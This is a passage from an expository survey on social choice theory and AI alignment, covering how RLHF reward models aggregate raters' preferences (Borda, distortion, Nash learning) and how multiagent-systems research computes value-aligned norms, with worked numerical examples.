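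The proofs are sound, but the advice doesn't follow from them alone. The theorems concern choices that affect how many people exist, and most of what a chatbot does has little to do with that. Eckersley's better example is hospital software that allocates doctors' time, which may have to trade lifespan against quality of life and fertility. Even if the software is undecided, that time still has to be allocated. Eckersley suggests that an undecided system could do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, but admits that none of these is ideal. A supervisor who breaks the tie will rely on some ranking of her own. Some philosophers avoid a circular ranking by accepting that enough barely good lives would be better than 1,000 excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a machine while people disagree so much. That is a sensible political judgement, but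 the theorems don't prove it.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training an AI while treating every rater equally. Many rules treat raters equally, though, and Arrow proved only that each must break one of his other conditions. These rules can pick different winners. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank X over Y over Z, 45% rank Y over Z over X, and 25% rank Z over X over Y. Y wins if we count only first places. If we instead eliminate Z, which has the fewest first places, its supporters move to X, and X beats Y by 55 to 45. Mishra has these two results the wrong way round. Because the choice of rule can change the result, his recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule is a good one.

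He uses Sen's theorem about individual rights to support his larger claim that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, the social ranking must place "nobody" above "Prude" and "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so respecting their unanimous preference makes the ranking circular. Sen proved that no rule covering all possible preferences can both respect unanimity and give at least two people a private matter to decide.

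In Mishra's own version, two raters judge statements about a political party, but the rankings he gives them don't produce a cycle, so his example fails to show the conflict. More importantly, Sen's theorem shows that a conflict arises for some sets of preferences, while Mishra infers the much stronger claim that any AI trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The conflict in Sen's example arises because each man cares about what the other reads. An assistant that lets users choose the tone of their own conversations can respect both of them, though it will occasionally pass up a swap they would both have accepted. Mishra suggests aligning each AI with a narrower group. This doesn't help in principle, because the theorem applies even to groups of two, but it may help in practice if the members disagree less.

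Classical theorems also need some adapting before they apply to a model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explains that the options in training are settings of a model's many parameters, whereas the classical results are about short lists of candidates. The next results start from the training method itself.

### Reward learning is already a voting rule

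During RLHF, the reward model learns to give each answer a score r, usually by fitting the *Bradley-Terry model*. This assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give each option a one-half probability of being chosen, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. The model treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion. When raters hold different views, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the model combines those views by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

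Write P(a,b) for the share of raters who prefer a to b. With m answers, the *Borda score* of an answer is the average share that prefers it when raters compare it with each alternative:

B(a) = [sum of P(a,b) over all b other than a] / (m − 1)

Now suppose that we have unlimited comparisons, spread equally over all pairs, and that the reward model can give each answer any score it likes. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means minimising the loss

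L(r) = −[sum over all ordered pairs of P(a,b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b))].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(a) is zero, which gives

sum over b ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b ≠ a of P(a,b) = (m − 1) × B(a).

Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides makes the left-hand side a sum over all the answers, including a. This sum is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher reward has a higher Borda score, and vice versa. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

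Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40 rank B over C over A. With only A and B on offer, A wins 60 to 40. If C is added and the options are scored by Borda count, with two points for each first place and one for each second place, B beats A 140 to 120.

| Answer | Share preferring it, by opponent | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 against B, 0.60 against C | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 against A, 1.00 against C | 0.70 |
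| C | 0.40 against A, 0.00 against B | 0.20 |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody thinks C is better than B. This violates Arrow's independence condition. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that A will beat B 42% of the time. The true figure is 60%. More data won't correct this, because the example already uses complete data.

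B is a defensible choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics reply that Borda rewards blandness. The result depends on which answers the developer happened to include, and on a step that looks like routine data cleaning. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the model. This turns Borda into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two and B wins one, so A is back in first place.

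Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters can gain by lying. If the 60 supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. A rater who sees one random pair would struggle to plan this, but an organised group that knew the candidates could do it.

After the score is fitted, further training raises the probability of B relative to that of A. This training usually penalises large changes to the original model, so A may remain the more common answer if that model strongly favoured it.

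### Near-duplicate answers

In the example above, every rater puts C directly below B, so C could be answer B with a spelling mistake. Borda's sensitivity to such copies is a known weakness, and it matters more for language models than for elections because a model can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer.

Adding a paraphrase of one response can change which response wins, even if raters judge the two versions equally good. Suppose 60 raters rank A over B over D, 25 rank B over A over D, and 15 rank B over D over A. If a response's score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, A wins by 0.725 to 0.70. Adding a paraphrase of D makes comparisons with D count twice. B does better than A in those comparisons, so B now wins by 0.80 to 0.77, and whether users get A or B depends on how many versions of D the model happened to write.

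Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang have proposed weighting each candidate answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Answers in a crowded region share that region's weight. If D and its paraphrase split one weight between them, the scores return to 0.725 and 0.70, and A wins again.

The guarantee requires that preferences change only slightly when an answer changes slightly. A spelling mistake can break this assumption. If B and its misspelt copy C share a weight equally in the first example, B still beats A, because all 100 raters prefer B to C. Someone also has to choose how to measure similarity. Software may rate two medical answers as almost identical when they differ only in the word "not", but a developer wouldn't want to treat them as one answer.

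### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. But a reward model can't score each answer independently, because it must also score answers that nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied *linear* reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting such a model can reverse a unanimous preference.

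Their proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. The table shows a small example with illustrative features and numbers. Sixty of the 100 raters score an answer by adding its detail to four times its warmth. The other 40 dislike detail and ignore warmth.

| Answer | Detail, warmth | Score for the 60 | Score for the 40 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| P′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
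| Q | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Q′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| R | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers R′ to R, the 60 because it is warmer and the 40 because it is shorter. But the Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.22 and warmth about 0.09, so the model scores R above R′. The model has only two weights, and the 12 pairs that mix the P, Q and R families largely determine them. R and R′ are so similar that their comparison has little influence on the weights, even though all 100 raters agree on it.

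Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the result already assumes complete rankings from everyone. Changing the loss formula wouldn't help either, since Ge and colleagues proved the same failure for a wide class of convex losses. Real reward models are more flexible than the one in the proof, and developers often train their features along with the weights. However, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to richer reward models. These results don't establish how often the failure occurs in practice. Perfect unanimity is rare, and the constructed case depends on a tiny difference between two answers.

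Ge and colleagues offer a different rule that avoids it. It discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. From the remaining rankings that a linear model can produce, it picks the one whose first answer has the best Copeland score, then does the same for second place, and so on. The rule also agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can do so. Using the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which answer the majority prefers in each pair, and developers would have to estimate both from a few comparisons per person. Ge and colleagues present their work as theory and don't claim to outperform existing RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that runs on real preference data. The algorithm produces fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than the linear Bradley-Terry fit,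 but doesn't eliminate them.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote for one answer over another doesn't show how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. If 80% of users find the information a nuisance, they will outvote the 20% who need it. But suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for each user in the majority and raises it by 20 points for each low-income student. Including it would then raise average utility by 3.2 points per user, yet training on the votes would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

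One theorem shows that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda ranking does match it in some cases, such as when people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. Comparisons leave out how strongly people feel, but this can be useful, because a rule that gave full weight to strong feelings would give a great deal of power to fanatics and to people who exaggerate.

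Votes carry some information about intensity if people choose somewhat at random. Someone who barely cares will pick each answer about half the time, while someone who cares a lot will nearly always pick the same one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this information can help. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that a user whose utilities differ by g picks the better answer with probability σ(βg). The parameter β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0, users pick either answer with equal probability. At β = 5, a user picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 0.2, and more than 99% of the time when it is 1.

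The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility that any model could deliver and the average utility that the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users might get only a quarter of what was possible. If each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

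when there are many answers. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, and for larger β it is close to β/2. RLHF without a limit on how far the model may move has a distortion of at most D², which is about 6.4 at β = 5, and at least roughly β when β is large.

To see where D comes from, suppose that β = 5. Suppose also that 9% of users get utility 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest, while the other 91% get 0 from the special answer and 0.04 from each of the others. The special answer wins about half of its comparisons, because its few supporters almost always choose it and everyone else chooses nearly at random. Its average utility is 0.09, about two and a half times that of any other answer, but all the answers win about equally often. Higher values of β make the problem worse because people then choose consistently even when their preference is weak.

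Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the model's reward as it moves away from the model it started as. (KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.) Gölz and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In their example, most users value one answer highly, a second slightly and a third not at all, while a tiny minority values only the third. Raters nearly always compare the second and third answers with the favourite, and the third wins slightly more often because the minority prefers it so strongly. The starting model almost never writes the favourite, and the penalty keeps it that way, so training can only shift probability between the other two. It shifts probability to the third, although the second would be better for nearly everyone.

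The penalty does this damage only in combination with a mismatch, in which raters mostly see an answer that the starting model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the answers for comparison come from the starting model itself, in the proportions it writes them. If the developer draws the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed β. All these bounds describe worst cases, and an average population could do much better. Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so the exponential result is unlikely to be final.

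### Asking each rater twice

If each person compares two answers only once, an indifferent population can't be distinguished from one that is strongly and evenly divided, since both split 50 to 50. Repeating the comparison helps because, if indifferent people choose at random, they will contradict themselves about half the time, while people with strong preferences will repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then maximise any social welfare function, including one that favours an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, which a plain sum treats as equal.

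Standard training would waste this information, because it pools all the comparisons and ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound D still applies to Borda, however many comparisons each user makes. So the developer must also record which answers came from the same person and analyze each person's answers together. People also remember their recent answers and may repeat a careless choice to seem consistent, which would make indifference look like a strong preference. Asking about different but related pairs would reduce this problem, as long as the assumptions connecting the pairs hold. The developer still has to choose the welfare function after she knows everyone's preferences.

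### Choosing at random

Other researchers skip the reward score and work directly with the votes on each pair. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities over answers that no other answer, or mixture of answers, beats on average in majority votes. In Mishra's example, where X beats Y by 10 points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 40, the maximal lottery gives X with probability 50%, Y with 40% and Z with 10%. Its expected margin against each of the three answers is zero. Any ranking of the three would overrule a majority.

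*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model. The developer trains the model against versions of itself to find one whose answers raters would prefer to any permitted rival's at least half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is never above D, the best possible guarantee when each user makes one comparison. This remains true with a KL penalty, if we compare the result with the best model that stays equally close to the starting one. The worst case for RLHF doesn't arise, because Nash learning compares the second and third answers directly, rather than by how each does against a favourite that the model can't use.

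Nash learning doesn't recover intensity, however. In the Pell Grant example, one of the two options wins 80 to 20, so the maximal lottery leaves the information out every time. In the example with A, B and C, it always picks A, which beats both rivals, so 40 raters always get their last choice. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however slight the difference. Randomness is also a drawback in some uses. We may be happy for a chatbot to vary its poems, but a tenant could fairly complain if another tenant with the same legal problem got better advice by luck.

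### Several reward models instead of one

A developer could also give each answer several scores instead of one. The usual approach is to sort raters into groups and train a reward model for each. Halpern and some of his colleagues on the survey have instead proposed a small collection of reward models, weighted so that together they reproduce the share of raters who prefer one answer to another, for every pair of answers. Two models would be enough for A, B and C. One would rank A over B over C, with a weight of 60%, and the other would rank B over C over A, with a weight of 40%. A chatbot could then show both A and B, ask which outlook the user shares, or choose between the two models at random. The collection preserves disagreement that a single score hides. But it matches only the votes, and very different populations can produce the same votes, so we can't assume that each model represents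 a real group of people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. They checked how often the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. A standard reward model did so 25.1% of the time. One version of their model did so 32.1% of the time when they compared answers by average score, but only 13.4% of the time when they used a pessimistic score near the bottom of each range. With the pessimistic score, it recognised helpful answers with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

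The improvement came from treating answers cautiously when the two sets of raters disagreed about them. This caution is good when the disagreement is about helping someone build a weapon, but it could suppress information about Pell Grants, which people also disagree about. The experiment tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, so it shows what training would encourage, but a chatbot might behave differently.

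Personal models take the idea further by giving each user a separate reward function, estimated from a few of that user's choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personal models also leave out the preferences of everyone except the user. A chatbot can give A to 60 people and B to 40, but the village's shuttle can drive at only one speed at a time, so someone must still decide how to weigh the passengers' wish to arrive sooner against the neighbours' air quality.

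## Computing norms from values

A village can set a speed limit for its shuttle by vote. It can also write down what the villagers value, predict the effects of each possible limit, and calculate which one serves those values best. Since about 2017, researchers in *multiagent systems*, the branch of computer science that studies groups of interacting programs, have developed this second way of choosing norms.

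Rules appeal to researchers in this field because a platform's owner often can't see inside the programs that use it. The owner of a website where two families' software agents bid for a flat, for example, can't rewrite either agent but can make every bid binding. So this research mostly concerns norms that an authority sets rather than norms that emerge without a designer.

### How well a norm serves a value

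*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) provides the central definition. It describes the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of *transitions*, each of which leads from one state to another through an action. For example, if a state records how much money a person has, the action "receive salary" leads from state "x" to state "x + salary".

In this model, a value is a preference over pairs of states. For a given value, Prf(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much a person prefers state s′ to state s. Someone who values gender equality would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay, and zero to a change that has nothing to do with equality. Each person has their own numbers for each value.

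A norm changes where actions lead. Under a 20% income tax, "receive salary" leads to "x + 0.8 × salary" instead. To find out how well the norm serves a value, we follow the possible *paths*, or sequences of transitions, through the changed world and average the preferences along them:

alignment = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

Suppose a norm allows two paths of two steps each, with preferences of 0.4 and 0.2 on one and −0.1 and 0.1 on the other. Its alignment is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. A positive alignment means the norm promotes the value, and a negative one means the norm works against the value. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's shows which serves the value better.

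Because the formula averages changes, a norm that preserves a good situation scores zero. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the model to a self-driving car. If the car always drives slowly, it stays safe, and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. If it drives fast whenever it is safe, it can pass from "safe" to "unsafe" to "accident", and they put the alignment at about −0.22. The slow norm scores higher, as it should. But they assume slow driving is perfectly safe in this calculation, although their own figures give it only a 90% chance of keeping the car safe. The basic formula also gives every path equal weight, however unlikely it is. Sierra and colleagues suggest using real probabilities where we know them.

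The average can also hide what happens along a path. If Prf is the difference between two states' scores, the intermediate scores cancel and the steps add up to the last score minus the first. A norm that leads a country through a famine and back to where it started then scores the same as one under which nothing changes. Sierra and colleagues recognise that some people prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, and suggest also looking at the variance.

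If Prf is not a difference of scores, a society can appear to improve forever while cycling through the same states. Condorcet's circular majorities, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are an example. Suppose each of three voters gives +1 to any move she likes and −1 to any move she dislikes. If a norm takes society from C to B to A and back to C, each step pleases two of the three voters, so the norm's average alignment is +1/3 however long it runs.

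The model also combines preferences across values and people, and the order can matter. Suppose Ann thinks moving a bus stop would be fairer but less safe, and scores the move 0.8 for fairness and −0.4 for safety. Bob thinks the reverse and scores it −0.4 and 0.8. A cautious rule judges any change by its worst score. If we apply that rule to each person's scores and then average the results, the move gets −0.4. If we first average the two people's scores for each value, the move gets 0.2 on both, so its worst score is 0.2. Using plain averages throughout avoids the problem but lets a large gain on one value make up for a loss on another.

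### Searching for the best tax

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use the definition to search for the norms that best align with given values. The designer first lists the variables that describe the society, then writes norms with adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate, and a function that measures each value in that setting. An optimisation algorithm then looks for the parameter settings that give the highest alignment. Their example is a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes, and a version with two people is small enough to solve by hand.

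The two people earn 8 and 2. A flat tax takes a fraction t of each income, and the government splits the revenue, 10t, equally between them. The first person ends up with 8 − 8t + 5t = 8 − 3t, and the second with 2 − 2t + 5t = 2 + 3t. We can measure equality by the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For two people, it is the gap between their final incomes divided by twice the total, or (6 − 6t) / 20 = 0.3(1 − t). A designer who cares only about equality will therefore choose t = 1, which gives each person 5.

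Now add a second value, low taxation. Let the score for equality be t, the share of the original inequality that the tax removes, and the score for low taxation be 1 − t². The square means that people mind a rise from 80% to 90% more than a rise from 0% to 10%. If equality has weight w, the total score is

w × t + (1 − w) × (1 − t²).

Its derivative is zero at t = w / (2(1 − w)), which is the best rate for w up to two thirds. For larger w, the best rate is 100%.

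| Weight on equality | Best tax rate | Incomes | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 7.6 and 2.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 7 and 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.5 and 3.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 5 and 5 | 0 |

The shape of the functions matters as much as the weights. If the score for low taxation is 1 − t, the best rate is 0% for any w below one half and 100% for any w above it. At exactly one half, all rates tie. No weights make 40% the single best rate, even if both people would accept it as a compromise. The best rate also depends on the units. With the squared function and equal weights, it drops from 50% to 15% if equality is measured by the fall in the Gini coefficient, 0.3t. Harsanyi's theorem left a similar choice of units open.

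*Multi-objective* methods don't need weights at the start. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) uses an evolutionary algorithm to optimise several values at once, whether or not they are compatible, and allows for groups of agents with different values. Such a search usually produces a set of trade-offs, where improving on one value means doing worse on another. In the tax example, every rate from 0% to 100% is such a trade-off, so somebody still has to choose the rate.

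Montes and Sierra provide two tools for examining the result. The first is the *Shapley value*, which divides the credit for an outcome among the norms that produced it. Collecting a 50% tax without sharing the revenue leaves incomes of 4 and 1, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.3. Without the tax there is no revenue to share, so the sharing norm alone also changes nothing. Together, the two norms lower the coefficient by 0.15. The Shapley value averages what each norm adds over every order in which they could be introduced, which credits each with 0.075 of the reduction. A designer who tested the tax alone would see no effect and might drop it.

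The second tool, *compatibility*, measures how norms chosen for one value perform on others. For example, a 100% tax is perfect for equality but scores zero for low taxation. Montes and Sierra also search for the norms most compatible with all the values, which may suit a divided society better than the best norms for any single value.

The two-person example leaves out people's reactions. Someone who faces a 100% tax has little reason to work, and if each person's income fell to 1, the Gini coefficient would still be a perfect 0. The method can handle this if the designer gives the simulated people realistic choices, but the result then depends on how well she models them. In their own example, Montes and Sierra assume perfect enforcement, so nobody can evade the tax.

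### Choosing rules that fit together

Many rules, such as a requirement to keep dogs on a lead, have no parameters to adjust and can only be adopted or rejected. The difficulty is choosing among many proposals that may conflict. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) mention in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* that Madrid's participation website hosted more than two thousand local proposals at the time.

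The method records whether two norms are incompatible, whether they are substitutes for each other, and whether one is a more general version of the other. Each norm gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the authority adopts the norm and 0 if it doesn't. Standard software looks for the set of norms with the highest total score, subject to constraints such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 for two incompatible norms.

In their example, an authority controls an airport border. It could let all passengers cross freely, register everyone's passport, or make everyone fill in a form. It could also require the form only from locals or only from visitors. If every norm is worth one point, four pairs of norms tie for first place. Each combines either free crossing or passport registration with a form for either locals or visitors.

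One of the winning pairs of norms lets all passengers cross without doing anything else but requires locals to fill in a form, which looks like a contradiction. The software accepts the pair because its list of incompatible norms includes free crossing and a form for everyone, but not free crossing and a form for locals. So the software can guarantee consistency only if somebody enters a complete list of relations.

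The choice of norms also depends on how they are scored. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues consider giving a norm credit for the narrower norms it covers. The version that applies to everyone then scores 3 points, because it covers itself and both narrower versions, and this is more than any pair scores.

The authority can also consider costs and the moral values that each norm supports. For example, if it values security more than freedom of movement, it will tend to prefer registering passports to allowing free crossing. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) develops quantitative and qualitative methods for making this choice. The qualitative methods are useful because an authority may be able to rank its values without being able to quantify how much more one matters than another.

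Serramia and his colleagues take as an input how much each norm supports each value, but Montes and Sierra think we have to work this out from the norm's effects. Their approach seems better for a tax, whose effect on equality depends on what people earn and how they respond. It is less convincing for a rule such as "don't read a colleague's messages", which many people think respects privacy even if breaking it harms no one.

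### One set of weights for many people

The tax example needed a weight for equality, but people disagree about what that weight should be. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression method by Lera-Leri and colleagues that finds a collective weight w by minimising the sum of |w − wᵢ|ᵖ, where wᵢ is person i's own weight. A larger exponent p gives large disagreements more influence. The method minimises total disagreement at p = 1 and squared disagreement at p = 2. As p grows towards infinity, only the largest disagreement counts.

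Suppose three people give equality weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest figure in each column is in bold.

| Collective weight | Total disagreement | Squared disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.24** | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 | **0.3** |

These are the median, the mean, and the midpoint between the two extremes. In the tax example with the squared function, they give tax rates of 12.5%, 33% and 50%, so the choice of p can quadruple the rate.

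Lera-Leri and colleagues associate p = 1 with utilitarianism and p = ∞ with egalitarianism. The utilitarian label depends on a person's loss growing in proportion to her distance from the collective weight. If the loss grows with the square of that distance instead, total welfare is highest at 0.4, the result for p = 2.

The choice of p also affects who can gain by exaggerating. If the third person claims a weight of 1 instead of 0.8, nothing changes at p = 1, because the median stays at 0.2. At p = ∞, the same claim moves the collective weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and the tax from 50% to 75%, which is closer to what she wants. An egalitarian rule that protects people with isolated views therefore also lets them gain by exaggerating those views.

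### Several agreements instead of one

A collective weight of 0.4 or 0.5 matches none of the three people's own weights. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues think it is often better to form several agreements than one. In their method, a person's value system contains her weights and her judgements of how well each option serves each value. Each person also sets a tolerance for how far an agreement may be from her own position.

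Each person starts with her own position and is linked to others whose positions are close enough to hers. At each step, she moves a little towards the people she is linked to, while her original position pulls her back. Two people lose their link if the distance between their positions exceeds the smaller of their tolerances, and new links can form. Eventually the network settles into groups whose members share a position. No central computer has to collect everyone's views, which is useful when those views are sensitive.

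Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in a 2020 consultation about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Other researchers had already estimated the participants' value systems from their ratings of six policies and the reasons they gave. With the strictest of four tolerances, the method produced 45 groups, many of them containing one person. Progressively looser tolerances produced 8, 3 and 1. Among the 8 groups, one ranked first the policy of making the municipality the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider, while another ranked it last.

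People's positions were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single agreements from Lera-Leri's regression. Some of this advantage comes from the grouping itself, since dividing people into more like-minded groups tends to bring each person closer to her group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also measured success with a squared-distance formula that their own method maximises, while regression with p = 1 minimises a different quantity.

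Having several agreements helps only if different groups can live under different rules. The municipality could favour residents' own energy generation in one district and large wind farms in another, but it couldn't charge two neighbours different tax rates based on their value groups without considerable dispute. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also suggest using the groups to target electoral campaigns, which would help politicians more than it would help residents agree.

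Their second test used the 2017 European Values Study, which covered 36 countries. At a medium tolerance, the countries formed two groups. The mainly Eastern European group, which included Italy and Portugal, gave more weight to religiosity, and the mainly Western European group gave more weight to permissiveness.

The labels are crude, because anyone who said that religion was not important in their life counted as permissive. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also report that the more religious group viewed both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably. This is surprising enough to suggest a mistake in the labels or the scales. On the survey's question about same-sex parents, for example, a high number meant disagreement. The algorithm would still produce a result if a scale were reversed, and a government relying on it could adopt the opposite of what people want.

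### Learning value systems from choices

Asking people to score every option against every value takes a lot of work. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tried to infer value systems from choices instead. They used data on 388 Swiss train travellers who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

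The method learns a *grounding*, a shared measure of how well each route serves three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. At the same time, it learns how much weight each group of travellers gives to each value. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict her choices, then adjusts each group's weights to fit its members. It assumes that people agree about what a value means and differ only in how much it matters to them.

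A single value system matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three matched 84.5%.

| Group | Travellers | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | about 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | about 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

Some evidence suggests that the groups are real. The algorithm wasn't given people's reasons for travelling, yet 23% of the time group were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group and 8% of the whole sample. But the number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a measure that balances accuracy against distinctness, and two groups scored best on it. They preferred three because two matched only 81.5% of choices, barely more than a single group did.

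The meaning of "comfort" is less certain. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both, the algorithm could rank either one as more comfortable. With a single value system, it put almost all the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this flexibility was the reason. If so, the learned measure of comfort may partly reflect whatever best predicted the choices. The learned groundings agreed perfectly with the researchers' definitions, but nobody had asked the travellers what comfort meant to them.

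Choosing a train journey is a single decision, but many AI systems make a series of decisions. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of actions and had it ask for more comparisons as it learned. They tested it on simulated people in two settings, a firefighting task that involves balancing professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and a driving task that involves balancing reaching the destination against safety and comfort.

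On comparisons that the programs hadn't seen, the new method matched 96.8% of preferences in the firefighter setting, compared with 92.2% for an existing algorithm and 91.5% for a version of the earlier method. In the car setting, the corresponding figures were 90.8%, 89.0% and 77.1%. The simulated people valued things by a weighted sum, as the method assumes, so the results show that the method can recover such weights when they exist, but not that real firefighters have them.

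### Who supplies the value functions

Most of these methods require someone to decide how to measure a value. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that their approach gives the system designer complete control over what a value means in a given setting. Baum called this decision "measurement", and it can determine the outcome before anyone discusses weights. A designer who measures equality by the Gini coefficient will score incomes of 8 and 2 the same as incomes of 80 and 20, though someone who cares about the absolute gap between rich and poor may think the second much worse.

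*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* points out that many methods rely on functions that measure how far a norm promotes a value, but usually don't define those functions mathematically. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) wrote that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, and offered one based on social psychology. It arranges values in a hierarchy from abstract concepts to specific, measurable properties. This makes the designer's interpretation of a value easier to inspect, but the designer still has to choose the properties.

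Learning the functions from behaviour reduces her control but does not remove it. In the train study, researchers still chose the three values and defined what counted as evidence for each. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also acknowledge that many reward functions can account for the same actions. Someone who always takes the fast train may value their time, or their employer may pay for the ticket.

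Explicit functions still have an advantage over a chatbot's reward model, whose scores don't show which values produced them. If the authority publishes its functions and lets people challenge them, a citizen who dislikes the 33% tax can see that it came from a weight of 0.4 and a squared function, and can argue about either. This matters a lot in a public decision.

Additive scoring also assumes that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. That is reasonable for time and comfort on a train, but many people would refuse to trade safety for profit, or honesty for almost anything. Barez and Torr admit that preferences may not add up this way and that they haven't tested their version of the model on real data. A designer can instead treat some values as constraints, so that the search considers only norms that respect them, but she then has to decide which values to protect this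 way.

### How hard it is to find a norm

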